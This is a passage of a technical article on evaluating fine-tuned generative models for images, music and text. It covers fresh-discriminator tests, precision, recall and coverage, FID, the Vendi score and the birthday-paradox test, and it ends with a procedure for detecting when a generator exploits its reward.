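The classifier's output also estimates the density ratio of real to generated data, which shows what the generator overuses. For the over-optimised generator, the ratios are 3.8 for A, 2.2 for B and 0.27 for C. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) recommends checking the classifier by weighting each generated sample by its ratio. If the weighted samples don't reproduce simple statistics of the real data, such as the share of each ending, the classifier is unreliable.

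The test is often too sensitive for images, and if accuracy is already near 100% before fine-tuning, it can't reveal further damage. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that classifiers working on raw pixels could tell generated images from real ones almost perfectly, whatever the visual quality, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns. They therefore ran the test on features from a pretrained image network.

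Another solution is to remove part of the image and train new classifiers on what remains, as Rafi, Rosa and colleagues did in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026). The table compares their results for two ways of reducing a 256 × 256 image to 16 pixels. A small crop keeps fine detail from one spot, while shrinking the whole image keeps only its rough layout and colours.

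| Generator | Accuracy on a 4 × 4 crop | Accuracy on the image shrunk to 4 × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (faces) | 96.3% | 58.4% |
| VD VAE (faces) | 85.9% | 69.3% |
| Latent diffusion (faces) | 82.5% | 58.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (many subjects) | 61.5% | 80.9% |
| Midjourney (many subjects) | 73.5% | 69.1% |

The generated faces differ from real ones mostly in fine detail. Stable Diffusion's images differ more in layout and colour, although part of that gap may reflect how photographers framed the real ImageNet pictures. Making the same comparison before and after fine-tuning would show at which scale a generator had moved away from the data.

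An accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that the distributions match, since another classifier might have told them apart. For the faces, Rafi and colleagues trained three architectures and reported the best result. The test can also miss a generator that copies its training data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest comparing the generated samples with both training and held-out data, because the two results should be similar if the generator hasn't memorised anything.

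### Separating quality from coverage

A fresh discriminator's accuracy reflects both bad samples and missing variety, which precision and recall measure separately. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) turn each image into a feature vector and draw a sphere around every real one that reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated images. When they restricted StyleGAN to its most typical faces, precision was high and recall low, the pattern expected of a generator that produces only a few safe outputs.

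Recall measures whether an outcome is present, not how often it occurs. The over-optimised song generator still uses all three endings, so its recall could remain perfect. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested this weakness by making nine of ten clusters in artificial data gradually rarer. The recall measure of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues failed the test, while coverage, from *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), passed. Coverage counts the real samples that have a generated sample in their neighbourhood, so it falls when part of the data becomes rare.

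Every measure that Räisä and colleagues tested failed many of their checks. All of them depended on the size of the dataset, and none reliably detected a large difference in one dimension when many others were identical. They could therefore miss an exploit that changes a single property, which a classifier can learn to look for. Räisä and colleagues advise against using any of these measures to decide whether a generator is good in absolute terms.

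The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of image features, doesn't separate quality from variety. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe two versions of StyleGAN with almost the same FID, one that made good faces with limited variety and another whose faces were nearly all poor. FID also varied by up to 14% between consecutive snapshots of one training run, so a small change is weak evidence that the generator has improved or worsened.

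### Counting distinct outputs

The Vendi score estimates how many different outputs a set effectively contains. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a matrix $K$ that holds the similarity of every pair of samples, with 1 for identical samples and 0 for wholly distinct ones. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

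If four outputs are completely different, $K$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All four eigenvalues of $K/4$ are 1/4, so the entropy is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ and the score is 4. If the four outputs are identical, every entry of $K$ is 1. The eigenvalues of $K/4$ are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the entropy is 0 and the score is 1.

In the GAPT paper, Wu and colleagues describe the score as the entropy itself, which would give 1.39 and 0 in these examples, but their published numbers must include the exponential. The entropy of $n$ eigenvalues can't exceed $\log n$, so if the published 26.65 were an entropy, it would require more than 370 billion chord sequences.

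The score depends heavily on the similarity measure. If an encoder gives every pair among four different songs a similarity of 0.9, the score is only 1.4. It is also computed without real data, so random noise can score very high, and Friedman and Dieng recommend using it alongside a measure of quality. The sensible target is the score of a set of real samples of the same size, not the highest possible score.

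The birthday-paradox test estimates how many distinct outputs a generator can produce by looking for duplicates. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if a generator can produce $N$ equally likely outputs, a sample of about $\sqrt{N}$ will probably contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, draw a sample, use a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, and inspect those pairs by eye. About 400 faces from a standard GAN were enough to find a near-duplicate at least half the time, which suggests that the GAN could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces. The duplicates didn't closely resemble any training image, so memorisation wasn't the cause. In a rough first test, the estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling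 off, which fits the earlier theorem of Arora, Ge and colleagues that small discriminators can miss a lack of variety.

A single output that makes up 10% of samples will also produce duplicates quickly, even if the rest are varied. The estimate of $N$ is then far too low, but the duplicates still reveal a serious fault. The test works poorly for blurry images, which are hard to compare. For chords, a tester should also run it on real songs, because many songs share a progression.

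### Simple statistics and human judges

Simple statistics can reveal an exploit and are easy to compute. Answer length exposed the failure of the frozen discriminator in both chatbot studies, and the monotony of ReaLchords showed in the number of notes per chord, which was lower on average than in real songs. It's better to compare whole distributions, though, because averages can hide a problem. If half of a chatbot's answers have 100 tokens and half have 900, the average is a normal-looking 500.

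Testing a generator under new conditions can expose tricks that work only in training. Wu and colleagues shifted melodies by six semitones at the sixteenth beat, and let GAPT play for twice the length it was trained on. Its harmony recovered quickly after the shift and stayed steady in the longer pieces. They measured only harmony in these tests, so repetition could have gone unnoticed.

People can judge qualities that no available statistic measures, such as the difference between Flow-GRPO's and Adv-GRPO's images that PickScore didn't capture. Judges shouldn't know which system made which sample, and the order of the samples should vary, as in the GAPT user study. They also need to see or hear several samples from each system, since they can't tell from one song whether a system's other songs sound the same. Human judgements are expensive, and people miss subtle artefacts that a classifier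 detects easily, though such artefacts may not matter to users.

### When the reward and the measure overlap

A measure is much less useful if it shares a model, or a model's training data, with the reward. Wu and colleagues measured GAPT's diversity with the chord encoder from one of its reward models. That encoder learned to match chords with melodies, so it may place two different chord tracks close together if they suit the same melodies. Fine-tuning also rewarded the generator for where its chords landed in this encoder's space. Any resulting bias could make the measured diversity too high or too low.

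The comparison of GAPT with and without its discriminator is less vulnerable, because both generators trained against the same encoder. The number of notes per chord also supports the same conclusion. An independent check would use an encoder trained on other songs for another purpose, such as predicting the next chord. Counting the distinct four-chord sequences in the output would need no encoder.

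Overlap between the discriminators and the evaluation metric has already misled image researchers. *Projected GANs Converge Faster* (2021) introduced GANs with several independent discriminators, each working on features from a different layer of a pretrained network. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) examined a GAN of this kind whose feature network had been trained to classify ImageNet pictures, as had the Inception network that FID uses. On faces, the GAN matched StyleGAN2's FID but produced more artefacts. Human raters preferred StyleGAN2, which also scored better on a version of FID that used CLIP features.

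In Adv-GRPO, Mao and colleagues used DINO features for one of the rewards and also reported DINO similarity as a result, so their human evaluation is the independent check. A newly trained discriminator on features from an unrelated network could supplement it. HPS is a weak check on a generator trained on PickScore because both scores build on CLIP and human preference data. Human judges are again the safest choice. A cheaper option is to test a candidate measure on pairs with a known fault, as Hong, Kao and colleagues did with distorted objects, before relying on it.

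### A procedure for practitioners

It helps to calculate every measure before fine-tuning, both for the starting model and between two random halves of the held-out real data. The comparison between the halves shows the result a perfect generator would get.

During training, it helps to log the scores of generated and held-out real samples separately for each discriminator and each scale, and to measure a co-trained discriminator's accuracy on new samples before it trains on them. The KL divergence from the starting model, the length distribution and the repetition rate are also worth logging. It also helps to calculate the Vendi score every few hundred steps, using an encoder that isn't part of the reward.

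Researchers should hold back a set of real data, at least one feature network and the human judges until the end. Choosing the best of many checkpoints is also optimisation, so a measure used for that choice no longer gives an independent result.

After fine-tuning, one can train fresh discriminators at two scales. The small-scale discriminators receive image crops or short windows of a song. The large-scale ones receive samples with the detail removed, such as shrunken images or songs reduced to one chord per bar. A discriminator that receives the whole sample can rely on small flaws, so its accuracy doesn't show which scale is at fault. The table lists what to look for if the reward has risen.

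| Change since the starting model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fresh discriminators are less accurate at both scales, and judges prefer the new samples | Real progress |
| Accuracy rises on crops or short windows but not on the reduced versions | Exploitation at a small scale, such as false texture or an overused chord change |
| Accuracy rises on the reduced versions but not on crops or short windows | Exploitation at a large scale, such as plausible bars that don't form a song |
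| Precision holds, but coverage and the Vendi score fall and duplicates appear in smaller samples | Loss of variety |
| The co-trained discriminator is near 50%, but a fresh one is well above it | The training discriminator is too weak or out of date |

If training includes a task reward, a fresh discriminator's accuracy can rise without any exploitation. For example, bug fixes that pass more tests than the human examples will differ from those examples. The developer therefore also needs a separate measure of task performance, such as tests not used in training. If the task reward rises while results on those tests stay flat or fall, the generator is probably exploiting the task reward.
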